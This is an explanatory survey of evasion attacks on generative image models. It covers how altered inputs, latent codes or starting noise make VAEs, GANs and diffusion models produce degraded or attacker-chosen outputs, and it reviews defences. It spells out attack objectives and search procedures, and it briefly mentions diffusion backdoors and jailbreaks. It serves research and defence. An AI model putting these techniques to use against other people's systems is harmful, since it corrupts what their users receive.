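# Evasion attacks on generative models: how altered latent codes and inputs produce bad outputs

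## How generative models make content, and what an evasion attack on them is

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Nearly all current generative models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters during training, and users of the finished model don't change them. An evasion attack takes place when the finished model is in use. The attacker changes only the model's input, not its parameters or training data, and the output comes out distorted, unrelated to what the user wanted, or exactly as the attacker intended. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, a survey of attacks on two older families of generative model, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) give the example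 of an attacker making a portrait generator draw shoes.

What an attacker can alter depends on how the model works. Research on these attacks mostly concerns variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models.

### What each model takes in

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks that developers train together. The encoder compresses an input x, say a photograph, into a latent code z, a vector with far fewer numbers than the photograph has pixels. The decoder expands z back into a picture x̂, and training pushes x̂ towards x. Strictly speaking, the encoder's output is a probability distribution over codes, Q(z|x), from which the program draws z at random, so the same photograph can come back slightly different each time. Sun and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

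```
L_VAE = −E[log P(x|z)] + KL( Q(z|x) ‖ P(z) )
```

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a fixed prior P(z), usually the standard normal distribution, and so keeps the codes of all inputs close together in one region. This lets the decoder also work without the encoder, since decoding a code drawn from the prior should produce a plausible new picture. An attacker can alter the photograph before it enters the encoder, which changes the code and therefore the decoded picture, or alter the code just before it reaches the decoder.

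A generative adversarial network (GAN) does without an encoder. Its generator turns a latent code, straight from the prior, into a picture. During training a second network, the discriminator, receives a mixture of generated and real pictures and outputs, for each, a probability that it is real. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

```
min over f_gen, max over f_dis:   E[log f_dis(x)] + E[log(1 − f_dis(f_gen(z)))]
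```

Developers hold the generator fixed while they adjust the discriminator to tell real pictures from generated ones, then hold the discriminator fixed while they adjust the generator so that its pictures pass as real. They alternate until neither improves, and can then discard the discriminator. The generator's only input is the latent code, so an attacker has to alter that. Training tests the generator only on randomly drawn codes, which are a tiny fraction of all possible codes. GANs for image translation, which restyle a photograph or fill in a missing part of it, take a picture as input instead of a code, so an attacker can alter the picture.

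Diffusion models reach a picture in many small steps. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of threats to these models, describe two processes. In the forward process, developers take a training picture x₀ and add a little random noise to it T times over, until only noise remains. A network ε_θ then learns to estimate how much noise a half-ruined picture contains:

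```
forward step:    x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · fresh noise
training loss:   E ‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y) ‖²
```

Here β_t sets the amount of noise at step t, ε is the noise that developers mixed into the training picture, and y is a condition such as a text prompt. To generate a picture, the program reverses this process. It draws a random array x_T from the standard normal distribution, then repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and removes part of it until a picture is left. In the original scheme, each step also adds some new noise. A later variant, the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), can leave out the new noise, so that for a given prompt the starting noise x_T alone determines the picture, just as the latent code does in a GAN. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes DDIM inversion, which computes the starting array for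 an existing picture so that someone can alter the array and generate again.

Many text-to-image systems use latent diffusion. They start from noise in the compressed space of a pretrained autoencoder, remove the noise step by step, and then decode the result into pixels. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which cross-attention layers feed into the noise removal at every step. An attacker can therefore alter the prompt or the starting noise. If the user supplies a photograph for the system to edit or animate, an attacker can alter that too, because it passes through an encoder much as it would in a VAE. *Immune2V* (2026), a paper on stopping video generators from animating people's photographs, describes earlier methods that target the encoder or the noise removal, and others that target cross-attention. The "attacker" in this work is someone who wants to protect the photograph,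 since the term refers only to the technique.

Chatbot-style text generators take a prompt and predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but they have no separately sampled latent code.

| Model | Input image | Prompt | Latent code or starting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Yes, when it reconstructs a given picture | No | Latent code, just before the decoder |
| GAN | Only in image-translation designs | No, though some designs take a label | Latent code |
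| Diffusion model | When the user supplies a picture to edit or animate | Yes, in text-to-image and similar systems | Starting noise |

### What counts as an evasion attack

The idea comes from work on classifiers, networks that sort an input into one of a fixed set of labels. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define an adversarial example as a sample whose classification the attacker can change to any chosen class, often with very little alteration. In the version that Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2013, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation δ that does this to a picture x under a classifier f:

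```
minimise ‖δ‖₂   subject to   f(x + δ) = y_target
```

That is a targeted attack. An untargeted one asks only that f(x + δ) differ from the true label.

A generator of pictures has no label to flip, so "wrong" needs another meaning. Sun and colleagues define an evasion attack as the careful crafting of a trained model's input so that the output is unsatisfactory. The input may be a sample such as a photograph, in which case they speak of an adversarial example, or it may be a latent code, which they call a latent adversarial example. They then allow for three sorts of bad result:

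- The model produces the intended output, but at low quality: a face comes out smeared.
- The model produces something the attacker picked in advance. It may lie inside the domain, as when an autoencoder for handwritten digits receives a 3 and returns a 7. It may also lie outside, like the shoe from the portrait generator, and then it is an output that the model should almost never produce.
- The model produces something the attacker did not specify, and all that matters is that it does not resemble the original output.

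Only the second kind requires a targeted attack. The other two can overlap, since a face smeared badly enough no longer resembles the original. It still matters which of the three a published attack achieves, because spoiling a picture is very different from making the model generate a chosen shoe.

### The common objective

Despite this variety, Sun and colleagues fit most of the attacks into one formula. For a GAN, the attacker searches for a code z that solves

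```
minimise   L_adv + λ · L_reg,     where   L_adv = Δ(x_target, f_gen(z))
```

The adversarial term L_adv measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants. Δ is a distance between two pictures, such as the sum of squared differences between their pixels. In an untargeted attack, the attacker can replace L_adv with the negative of the distance between the new output and the original, so that increasing that distance lowers the total.

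The regularising term L_reg penalises conspicuous changes. If a defender rejects incoming codes that do not look like draws from the prior, the attacker needs a code that produces a shoe and also passes this check. L_reg can then compare statistics of the code, such as the mean and variance of its entries, with those expected under the prior. In an attack on the picture that enters a VAE, the term is Δ(x, x_original), the distance between the altered picture and the original. This term is printed in the survey with a minus sign, so a larger alteration would lower the total. The sign is evidently a mistake, because the surrounding text treats small distortions as success. A term that rewards distance is correct for one unusual group of attacks, in which the attacker seeks a large change to the input or the code that barely changes the output.

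The weight λ sets the balance between reaching the target and staying close to the starting point. When λ is close to zero, the search puts almost no weight on staying close and may end with a code or picture that anyone would flag. A very large λ keeps the search very near the starting point.

In practice, the attacker searches by gradient descent. The attacker samples a code from the prior, runs the generator, computes the total, moves each number in the code slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. Against a VAE, the attacker can adjust the pixels of the input in the same way. L_adv can then take a second form, Δ(f_enc(x), f_enc(x_target)), which compares latent codes instead of finished pictures. This form assumes that the decoder will produce nearly the same picture from nearly the same code.

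Attacks on diffusion models often replace the penalty with a hard limit on the size of the perturbation. *Anti-I2V* (2026), another paper on shielding photographs from video generators, describes the usual form, in which the attacker chooses a perturbation of magnitude at most η that disrupts the diffusion process, as measured by the diffusion loss. Attackers usually do this with projected gradient descent, which brings the perturbation back within the limit after any gradient step that takes it outside.

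All of these quantities are proxies for human judgement. A low Δ means that two arrays of numbers are close together, but a person might still not recognise the result as a shoe, or might notice the change to the photograph. Researchers sometimes judge whether the attack worked by using a surrogate classifier, a separate network that labels the output, but the surrogate can mislabel it.

### What the attacker has to know

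Computing a gradient through a model requires its parameters, and published attacks differ a good deal in the access they assume. Sun and colleagues call an attacker who knows the parameters white-box and one who sees only the outputs black-box. They add a partial black-box attacker, who lacks the parameters but has more than the outputs, typically the latent code or knowledge of the distribution it comes from. An internal attacker has access to the training data and the training algorithm.

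White-box access is common wherever developers publish a model's code and parameters, as Wei and colleagues point out. Access to the latent code or the starting noise is perhaps harder to assume. Someone who runs an open model at home can set either one, but someone who types prompts into a website usually cannot. In that case, an attack through the latent code works only if the attacker can intervene between the user and the model. When the attacker lacks the model's parameters, a partial workaround is to build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one, as Vassilev and colleagues describe for classifiers.

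Researchers use "gray-box" in different ways, so two gray-box attacks may have very little in common. Wei and colleagues use it for an attacker who can read a diffusion model's intermediate result after each step of noise removal but doesn't have the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use it for any attacker with between full and minimal knowledge, including one who has the architecture and the parameters and lacks only the training data.

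### Poisoning, backdoors and generators as tools

Poisoning can produce the same bad pictures as evasion, but the attacker acts during training, by adding crafted samples to the training set or altering part of the training procedure, such as the loss function. In most cases, the two can be told apart by giving the model a clean input afterwards. After an evasion attack, the model works as well as before because the attack didn't change it, while a poisoned model keeps the wrong parameters it learned.

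Backdoor attacks pass that test but are still poisoning. The attacker trains the model to react to a hidden trigger, and inputs without the trigger give normal outputs. Wei and colleagues list a backdoor attack on diffusion models that produces a picture of the attacker's choice when the starting noise or starting image contains the trigger. At the moment of use, this looks exactly like evasion through the starting noise, but it works only because somebody corrupted the training first. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the inputs at use.

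Evasion attacks on generative models can also be confused with attacks that use a generative model as a tool against a classifier. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters a latent code in the VAE of a diffusion model until the decoded picture fools a classifier, and *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) searches the latent space of a GAN for the same purpose. The attacker changes latent codes, as in an evasion attack on the generator, but the classifier gives the wrong answer. Titles and abstracts do not always make this clear. Alotaibi and Ahmed identify six roles that diffusion models play in attacks, and the diffusion model is the victim in only one of them.

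### Where current surveys put the attack

In 2021, Sun and colleagues found only seven papers on evasion attacks against generative models, all of them on GANs and VAEs. Diffusion models have since taken over much of image generation, and attacks on them are classified differently. Wei and colleagues divide the threats to diffusion models into privacy, robustness, safety, fairness, copyright and truthfulness. They put what Sun and colleagues called evasion under robustness, as "adversarial attacks" that alter inputs such as the prompt or the starting noise. They put jailbreaks, which are inputs that get unsafe content past a filter, under safety because jailbreaks are meant to produce forbidden content, while adversarial attacks are meant to produce incorrect content. They also put backdoors under safety.

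The survey lists eight attacks under robustness and labels five as black-box, two as white-box and one as gray-box. These labels are not entirely reliable. One of the attacks labeled black-box has a "vanishing gradient problem" among its limitations, which is hard to reconcile with an attacker who sees only outputs.

NIST's taxonomy is less clear about whether evasion applies to generative models. Vassilev and colleagues give evasion a full chapter for predictive systems, which include classifiers, but no entry of its own for generative ones. The closest equivalent is an "integrity violation", in which an attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce output that suits the attacker. NIST has acknowledged an error on the page where the index of attacks begins, but the introduction also omits evasion, listing only poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection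 for generative systems. However, NIST's web page summarising its work does list evasion among the attacks on generative AI.

In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) still use the older terms of poisoning at training time, evasion at inference time and abuse at deployment. But their own ordering of attacks starts with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads, and ends with attacks on groups of AI agents. It does not include altered latent codes or starting noise.

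## Altered images that a variational autoencoder reconstructs as something else

The first evasion attacks on generative models date from 2016 and 2017, when two groups altered the picture entering a variational autoencoder so that a different picture came out. The models were tiny by current standards, and the pictures were handwritten digits, house numbers and small images of faces. But later attacks on AI photo editors used one of their methods, and the early papers disagree with each other on some points.

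### The compression scenario

Someone who feeds an altered photograph to their own autoencoder and gets a bad copy back has harmed nobody. In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) therefore first looked for a situation with a victim, and chose compression. A sender and a receiver who want to exchange pictures using less data each keep a copy of the same VAE. The sender runs the encoder and transmits only the latent code, which is much smaller than the picture, and the receiver runs the decoder.

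The attacker also has a copy of the VAE but can't change the data sent between the sender and the receiver, so the attacker puts an altered picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes the picture, encodes it and sends the code. The receiver decodes it and sees something else, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. Neither of them has an obvious reason to be suspicious, because neither has seen both images.

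The same attack works when someone compresses pictures, stores them on a disk and opens them later. Kos and colleagues also mention surveillance. If a camera system compresses its video this way before other software analyses it, that software receives the decoder's output.

In their notation, the whole model is a function G that encodes and then decodes, and the attacker looks for the altered picture x* closest to the original x that produces an output of the desired class:

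```
G(x) = f_dec(f_enc(x))
minimise L(x, x*)   subject to   oracle(G(x*)) = y_target
```

The oracle is any reliable way to check whether an output belongs to the target class. An attacker who needs only one picture can make many attempts and choose the best by eye, but has to use a classifier when thousands are needed.

The scenario assumes that the attacker has white-box access, which is plausible if the sender and receiver use a published model. It also assumes that the VAE can already reconstruct pictures of the target class. This is easy to arrange when the attacker wants to turn one digit into another, but Kos and colleagues give no evidence that a VAE trained only on kittens could produce a payment request. The sender and receiver would need a model that handles a very wide range of pictures, which the researchers did not test. They note that compression schemes based on neural networks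 already existed, but say they did not attack those either.

### Three losses

Each of the three attacks minimises a sum of the same form:

```
λ · L(x, x*)  +  L_attack(x*)
```

The first term is the usual weighted penalty on changes to the picture. The attacks differ only in the second term:

```
classifier attack:   cross-entropy( f_class(f_enc(x*)), y_target )
VAE-loss attack:     KL( Q(z|x*) ‖ P(z) )  +  reconstruction error( G(x*), G(x_target) )
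latent attack:       ‖ f_enc(x*) − f_enc(x_target) ‖₂
```

In the classifier attack, the attacker leaves the VAE unchanged and trains a small extra network, f_class, to predict the digit from a latent code. The attacker then alters the input image until f_class predicts the target digit. This reduces the problem to fooling a classifier, so the attacker can use any existing method for doing that. Training f_class requires labelled images from the target class and at least one other class.

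The VAE-loss attack reuses the VAE's training loss, but compares the output with the VAE's reconstruction of a chosen target picture instead of with the input. The attacker computes that reconstruction once, before searching for an altered image. Each step of the search requires a full pass through the encoder and decoder.

The latent attack uses only the encoder. The attacker encodes the target picture, then alters the original until its code is as close as possible to the target's. Kos and colleagues also tried using the average code of all the training digits in a class as the target. They suggest that an attacker who wants a thin or slanted digit could average the codes of several thin or slanted ones.

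### The experiments

Kos and colleagues attacked models trained on three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (cropped colour photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (more than 200,000 celebrity faces, which they scaled to 64 by 64 pixels). The latent codes had 50 numbers for MNIST, 1,024 for SVHN and 2,048 for CelebA. The researchers built both plain VAEs and VAE-GANs, which add a GAN's discriminator during training to make the reconstructions sharper. Most of their published results are for the VAE-GAN.

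For the two digit collections, an automatic test determined whether each attack succeeded. It reconstructed the altered picture, encoded the reconstruction and gave the new code to f_class. The attack counted as a success if f_class then output the target digit. Using f_class to label the altered picture directly would have tested whether the classifier was fooled, not what the decoder drew. Decoding and re-encoding raised the classifier's accuracy on altered pictures by 60% on average.

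The table gives their figures for the size of the change and the running time. They published success rates separately for each pair of starting and target digits, so the last two columns are plain averages over the 90 pairs. For the latent and VAE-loss attacks, the averages use the results with a single target picture.

| Attack | Mean L2 change, MNIST | Mean L2 change, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 examples, MNIST | Seconds per 1,000 examples, SVHN | Target reached, MNIST | Target reached, SVHN |
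|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 | 274 | 22% | No effective setting found |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 | 895 | 84% | 3% |
| Latent | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 | 242 | 76% | 51% |

The L2 change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a change of 2.96 comes to 2.96/√784, or about 0.106 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as they usually do, that is about a tenth of the full range, or 27 of the 255 grey levels. A change of this size should be easy to see on a black background. But its size alone doesn't explain the attack's effect, because when Kos and colleagues added random noise of the same magnitude, the reconstructions didn't change in any significant way.

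The VAE-loss attack takes three to four times as long as the latent attack because its loss requires decoding at every step. It still needs less than a second per picture, so speed would rarely be a reason to choose one over the other.

### A fooled classifier and a wrong picture

The classifier attack on MNIST was almost perfect when judged by the classifier alone. The accuracy of f_class on the altered digits fell to about 2% when the target was the digit 0 and to 0% for every other target, and its wrong answers were nearly always the attacker's target.

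The decoder often produced a digit other than the target. When the target was 4, the success rate after the extra pass was zero for all nine starting digits. Most of the reconstructions looked like a 5, and images that started as a 5 came out looking like a 0 or a 3. Across all the pairs, the attack fooled f_class nearly every time, but the decoder produced the intended digit in only about 22% of cases.

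Kos and colleagues attribute this to errors in the classifier, which sometimes confidently labels codes that lie far from those of the training data. The classifier assigns a label to every point in a 50-dimensional space, but its training only checks the labels at points where real digits land. The search only has to cross the boundary into the "4" region, so it can end up far from the codes of actual 4s. The decoder wasn't trained on codes there either, and produces a 5 or a smear. The latent attack avoids this problem by targeting the code of a real picture, which the decoder can turn into the right digit.

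This result affects how to interpret any paper that uses a surrogate classifier. An evasion attack on the generator must control its output, which is much harder than fooling a network attached to the latent code.

### Why the untargeted version failed

Kos and colleagues also tried to push the code as far as possible from the original, with no target. They report that this usually failed to produce a reasonable adversarial example, because the loss has no lower limit. The distance between two codes can always grow, so the search keeps going.

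The weight λ does not always limit the change to the picture. The search minimises λ times the change to the picture, minus the change to the code. If one unit of change to the picture moves the code by more than λ units, each further step lowers the total and the picture gets steadily worse. A targeted loss doesn't have this problem, because the distance to a fixed target cannot fall below zero.

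A quicker untargeted method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient of the VAE loss, also rarely worked. Among 100 digits, it changed the class of none of the plain VAE's reconstructions and only two of the VAE-GAN's, turning a 6 into a 0 and a 9 into a 4.

Untargeted attacks on VAEs are also possible. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes one that has no target and just produces a drastically different code. One way to control such a search is to set a hard limit on the perturbation, as later attacks on diffusion models do, because a bounded change to the image can move the code only a limited distance.

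### Is the latent attack always the best?

Kos and colleagues write in their summary that the latent attack "consistently gives the best results in our experiments", but their figures support this on only one of the three datasets.

On SVHN, by their count, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros after the latent attack, but only about 5 were after the VAE-loss attack. The surrogate classifier's averages of 51% and 3% show the same gap, although it was much stricter than the human eye, or perhaps just less accurate. For a target of 0, it accepted between 48% and 71% of the latent attack's results, depending on the starting digit.

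Even here, the comparison is not quite fair, because the latent attack changed the pictures more (2.80 against 2.36). Some of its successes are also unimpressive. Of the 12 altered house numbers that Kos and colleagues examined closely, 11 came out as zeros, but two of the altered pictures already looked like zeros before they entered the VAE, and two more could be read as either digit. In the compression scenario, a sender who meant to send a 7 would probably notice that the picture looked wrong.

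On MNIST, the VAE-loss attack succeeded 84% of the time on average, against 76% for the latent attack, though it needed larger changes. The difference comes entirely from the digit 8, which the latent attack never produced from any starting digit. Without that target, the latent attack's average rises to about 85%, against 83% for the VAE-loss attack. The target picture was probably an unlucky choice, since aiming at the average code of all the 8s gave success rates from 12% to 100%. Kos and colleagues call the two attacks similar on MNIST, which seems right.

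The claim fails on CelebA. Faces don't fall into natural classes, so there is no success rate, and Kos and colleagues judged the results by eye. They liked most of the latent attack's reconstructions but wrote that the VAE-loss attack's were even better. The VAE-loss attack also changed the photographs less, with a mean L2 change of 8.98 against 9.78 (0.081 and 0.088 per pixel value). The change was smaller partly because they used a larger λ, 0.75 instead of 0.5, but a larger λ should also make the target harder to reach, and they still judged the reconstructions better.

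Another comparison in the paper should not be used as evidence, because some of its figures appear to be a copying error. Kos and colleagues report that the two attacks gave identical results on MNIST when both used the same target pictures, and say this is expected because only the loss differed. But the two sets of figures match to the second decimal in all 90 cells, which two different searches are unlikely to produce, and the caption on the second set describes a different experiment.

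### Blur and a near-linear trade-off

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, had much less success with the output. They tried to bring the reconstruction directly towards the target picture and managed only to blur it. So they turned to the latent code, on the grounds that everything the decoder receives has to pass through it, and solved

```
minimise   Δ(z_a, z_target) + C · ‖d‖     with all pixels of x + d in the valid range
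```

Here d is the perturbation, z_a is what the encoder produces from the altered picture, and C plays the part of λ. This is the latent attack of Kos and colleagues with a different distance. The encoder of a VAE produces a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the code, and Tabacof and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the two distributions. For normal distributions, it has a simple form, shown here in one direction:

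```
Δ = Σ over code entries of   log(σ_t / σ_a) + ( σ_a² + (μ_a − μ_t)² ) / (2σ_t²) − 1/2
```

The attack therefore has to match the variance of the target's code as well as its mean. A difference in means also counts for more where the target's variance is small. Kos and colleagues compared the codes by Euclidean distance, which weights every entry equally.

Tabacof and colleagues attacked VAEs with 20 latent variables for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, as well as deterministic autoencoders, whose encoders produce a single code instead of a distribution. They drew 25 random pairs of original and target and ran the attack on each pair with 100 values of C between 2⁻²⁰ and 2²⁰. There is no sharp line between a good and a bad imitation of a target, so instead of counting successes at one value of C, they plotted how far the altered picture had moved from the original against how far the output still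 was from the target. They averaged each point over 100 random draws of the code.

Small changes of the kind that fool classifiers barely affected the reconstructions. With larger changes, the output approached the target roughly in proportion to the distortion of the input, until the code practically matched the target's and further distortion brought the output no closer. Tabacof and colleagues had hoped to find a point where a little more noise flips the output, but they found none for either type of autoencoder. By adjusting C by hand, they did find compromises in which the altered picture still resembled the original and the output came near the target. MNIST was much more resistant than SVHN, and the VAEs were slightly more resistant than the deterministic models.

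They ran the same procedure on classifiers for comparison. The probability of the wrong class jumped suddenly as the distortion grew, but the logits, the raw scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities, changed in a nearly straight line too. The conversion from logits to probabilities turns a small lead into near-certainty. A VAE has no such last step, so an attacker has to add more distortion to make the output look more like the target.

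That explanation fits the data, but the data come only from small pictures and simple networks. Tabacof and colleagues planned to test larger ones, along with DRAW, a more elaborate VAE that builds its picture over several steps.

### A measure without a success threshold

Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, compared both kinds of attack on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA and summarized each trade-off curve by the area under it. They rescaled both axes so that a distortion of 1 equals the distance between the original and the target. A small area means the attack worked well, and an area near 1 means the output hardly approached the target however much the attacker distorted the input.

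If the output approaches the target linearly as distortion increases and reaches it at distortion h, the area is a triangle of size h/2. A score of 0.27 then corresponds to a distortion of 0.54, a little over halfway from the original to the target. Simply cross-fading one picture into the other, without an attack, would give a score of about 0.5.

For each collection, they used 20 pairs of pictures and 51 values of C, and averaged 128 attacks for each point. The table shows their scores, multiplied by 100, for four of the models. In each cell, the first figure is for the latent attack and the second is for the attack on the output.

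| Model | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple VAE | 27 / 35 | 19 / 19 | 31 / 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 35 / 56 | 18 / 19 | 28 / 24 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 71 / 29 | 74 / 21 | 81 / 29 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 91 / 69 | 96 / 34 | 97 / 40 |

For the two ordinary VAEs, the latent attack worked better on MNIST, the attack on the output worked better on CelebA, and the two did equally well on SVHN. The CelebA result agrees with what Kos and colleagues found by visual inspection, though they used a different model and measure.

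DRAW was the most resistant model. It uses a recurrent network, which works on the picture in repeated steps, and an attention mechanism, which focuses on one patch at a time. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues attribute its resistance to both features. The scores against the latent attack support this explanation. Against the attack on the output, however, the repeated steps made little difference without attention. The average score over the three collections was 27 with one step and 26 with sixteen. An attacker can choose whichever attack works better, so a defender should look at the lower number in each cell. By that standard, the sixteen-step model without attention is about as easy to attack as a simple VAE.

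As in 2016, no attack produced a convincing copy of the target without visibly distorting the input. *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack* (2020), one of the later attempts to harden autoencoders, adopts both the targeted attack and the area measure.

### Why the papers disagree

Sun and colleagues describe a dispute in which Tabacof and colleagues could not attack the output, and Kos and colleagues then showed that such an attack works on a VAE-GAN. Kos and colleagues' own account is much the same. They noted that the failed attempt sounded similar to their VAE-loss attack, which they found "very successful", and that Tabacof and colleagues didn't explain their exact settings.

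The two papers contradict each other only on MNIST. Tabacof and colleagues worked with MNIST and SVHN, and on SVHN the VAE-loss attack of Kos and colleagues also failed, with a success rate of 3%.

The decoder may account for part of that, since plain VAEs tend to produce blurry pictures. Kos and colleagues found the VAE-GAN's reconstructions noticeably better, and they also used a larger code, with 50 numbers for a digit instead of 20. An output halfway to the target would probably look like blur in a plain VAE and like a somewhat odd digit in a VAE-GAN. Kos and colleagues also aimed at the VAE's own reconstruction of the target picture, which the decoder can certainly produce, while Tabacof and colleagues describe reducing the distance to the target picture itself.

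But the decoder cannot be the full explanation, because Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues got respectable scores by attacking the output of plain VAEs, trying to make it match the target image directly. On SVHN, this worked as well as the latent attack. Two of them had reported only blurry results in 2016, and they don't explain the change.

The weight λ on the change to the picture probably matters more than the papers acknowledge. On SVHN, Kos and colleagues set λ to 10 for both the latent attack and the VAE-loss attack. The same value has different effects in the two attacks, because one loss measures a distance between codes of 1,024 numbers and the other measures an error over thousands of pixel values. The VAE-loss attack changed the pictures less than the latent attack did, as one would expect if the penalty was restricting it. A smaller λ might have made it more successful. Gondim-Ribeiro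 and colleagues tried 51 values of the weight for every pair of pictures, and the gap between the attacks on SVHN disappears in their results. The models also differed, so this doesn't prove that λ was the cause, but it makes the figures of 85 and 5 out of 100 a weak basis for preferring one attack to the other.

The papers also define success differently. Kos and colleagues accept any output that reads as the target digit, such as any 0. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues object that this tests whether the output has the right class, not whether it looks like the target, and that it works only for labelled data. They instead measure how close the output is, pixel by pixel, to one particular image. An attack that turns a 7 into a clean 0 with the wrong slant passes the first test but does badly on the second. So the two groups do not really contradict each other when one calls VAEs vulnerable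 and the other calls them hard to attack. In the compression scenario, the right test depends on the message. An attacker changing a digit in a house number needs only the right class, but a forged contract has to be legible throughout.

### Randomness in the code

An attack on a VAE can also fail after a successful search because the decoder normally receives a random draw from the encoder's distribution, z = μ + σ·ε, where ε is fresh standard normal noise. Even if the attacker has moved μ exactly onto the target's code, the code that reaches the decoder can still be far from it when σ is large.

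In a 2020 paper on autoencoders that detect anomalies in network traffic, Yang and colleagues suspected that this explains the poor results of earlier attacks. According to Sun and colleagues, Yang's team added a penalty on the variance to the attacker's loss, which steers the search toward an altered input whose code is both close to the target and nearly certain. The attack then worked well with smaller changes to the input, but the search was harder because the perturbation had to satisfy one more condition.

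*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) supports the same idea by testing a defense. In one experiment, the researchers trained VAEs with a constant added to σ, so that the encoder could never be very certain. Raising the constant increased the margin of robustness, which is roughly how large a change to the input the model can tolerate. It also made the model more likely to reconstruct the original picture under attack.

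It is less clear that randomness explains the early results. Kos and colleagues left it out of their main experiments by passing the mean straight to the decoder. When they tested random draws separately, the visible change was small on most examples and the attack generally still worked, so σ does not seem to have been the main obstacle for their models. Both Tabacof and colleagues and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues averaged over random draws. Randomness could have made their attacks somewhat less successful, but neither group reported by how much.

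A practical compression program would most likely send the mean rather than a random sample, because users don't want a slightly different picture each time they open a file. Sending the mean would remove whatever protection the randomness gives.

### Where VAE encoders are used now

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) lists image generation and signal communication among the applications of these models. Signal communication is close to the scenario that Kos and colleagues proposed as a thought experiment, in which an attacker plants a picture for somebody else to compress and send.

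In image generation, the encoder is now usually one part of a larger system, such as a latent diffusion model that edits or animates photographs. Open models make it easy to get the white-box access that Kos and colleagues assumed. People can use the latent attack to protect their photographs from AI editing, by altering a photograph so that its code matches that of an unrelated picture. Their task is easier than the attacker's in the compression scenario, because they only need the edited picture to come out wrong.

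## Attempts to make autoencoders resist altered images

The researchers who first attacked VAEs left open how to defend them. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) argued in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* that VAEs are easy to attack because a small change to the input image can move the code a long way, and a small change to the code can make the decoder produce a quite different image. Most later defences try to limit one or both of these effects.

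### Noisier codes and extra layers

A VAE can behave like a lookup table if its encoder adds almost no noise to the code. Each training picture has its own exact code, and the training loss doesn't force neighbouring codes to produce similar pictures. With more noise, the decoder receives a slightly different code for the same picture each time, so it has to learn to produce roughly the same picture from all of them.

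The simplest way to get more noise is to multiply the Kullback–Leibler term of the training loss by a factor β greater than 1, which gives a β-VAE. This makes the reconstructions much worse, so Willetts and colleagues put the extra weight on only one part of that term, the total correlation (TC):

```
TC   = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z_1) · q(z_2) · … · q(z_n) )
loss = L_VAE + (β − 1) · TC
```

Here q(z) is the encoder's distribution averaged over the training pictures. The TC is zero when the n entries of the code vary independently. Other researchers had designed this penalty to give each entry a recognisable meaning, such as hair colour. Willetts and colleagues found that the penalty helped against attacks even when the entries became no more meaningful.

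The full defence, the Seatbelt-VAE, has several layers of latent codes, penalises the total correlation of the top layer and feeds every layer to the decoder. The penalty didn't help when the layers formed a chain and the decoder received only the bottom one, probably because an attacker then had to control only that layer.

They tested the models on pictures of chairs, computer-generated faces and CelebA, with 10 pairs of original and target pictures per collection and 50 values of λ per pair. On the chairs and the computer-generated faces, the largest β raised the attacker's final loss in the latent attack by a factor of about ten million. This factor overstates the improvement, because a Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit. A more useful measure is the negative log-likelihood, or how unlikely the target picture is given the attacked code, which only doubled.

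The researchers also trained classifiers on the latent codes and attacked the VAE that produced them. On SVHN, accuracy fell from 72% to 15% with a plain VAE and from 78% to 57% with a Seatbelt-VAE. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, it fell from 57% to 16% with the plain VAE and from 48% to 39% with the Seatbelt-VAE, so the defence lowered accuracy by nine points without an attack.

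Raising β also makes reconstructions worse, though quality falls more slowly in a Seatbelt-VAE than in a single-layer model with the same penalty. Faces reconstructed by a four-layer Seatbelt-VAE with β = 20 were still recognisable.

This defence has no hidden part, so a white-box attacker automatically faces all of it. Willetts and colleagues also adapted the latent attack to match the target's codes in all layers at once, which worked better than attacking only the top or bottom layer.

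Extra layers without the penalty seem to add little resistance to attacks. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* describes a successful attack on only the upper layers of NVAE, a large hierarchical VAE trained on faces. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) proposes a partial remedy, a hierarchical VAE whose top layer receives a mathematical summary of the picture. In tests with 50 pictures from each collection, its reconstructions changed less under attack than those of a comparable model.

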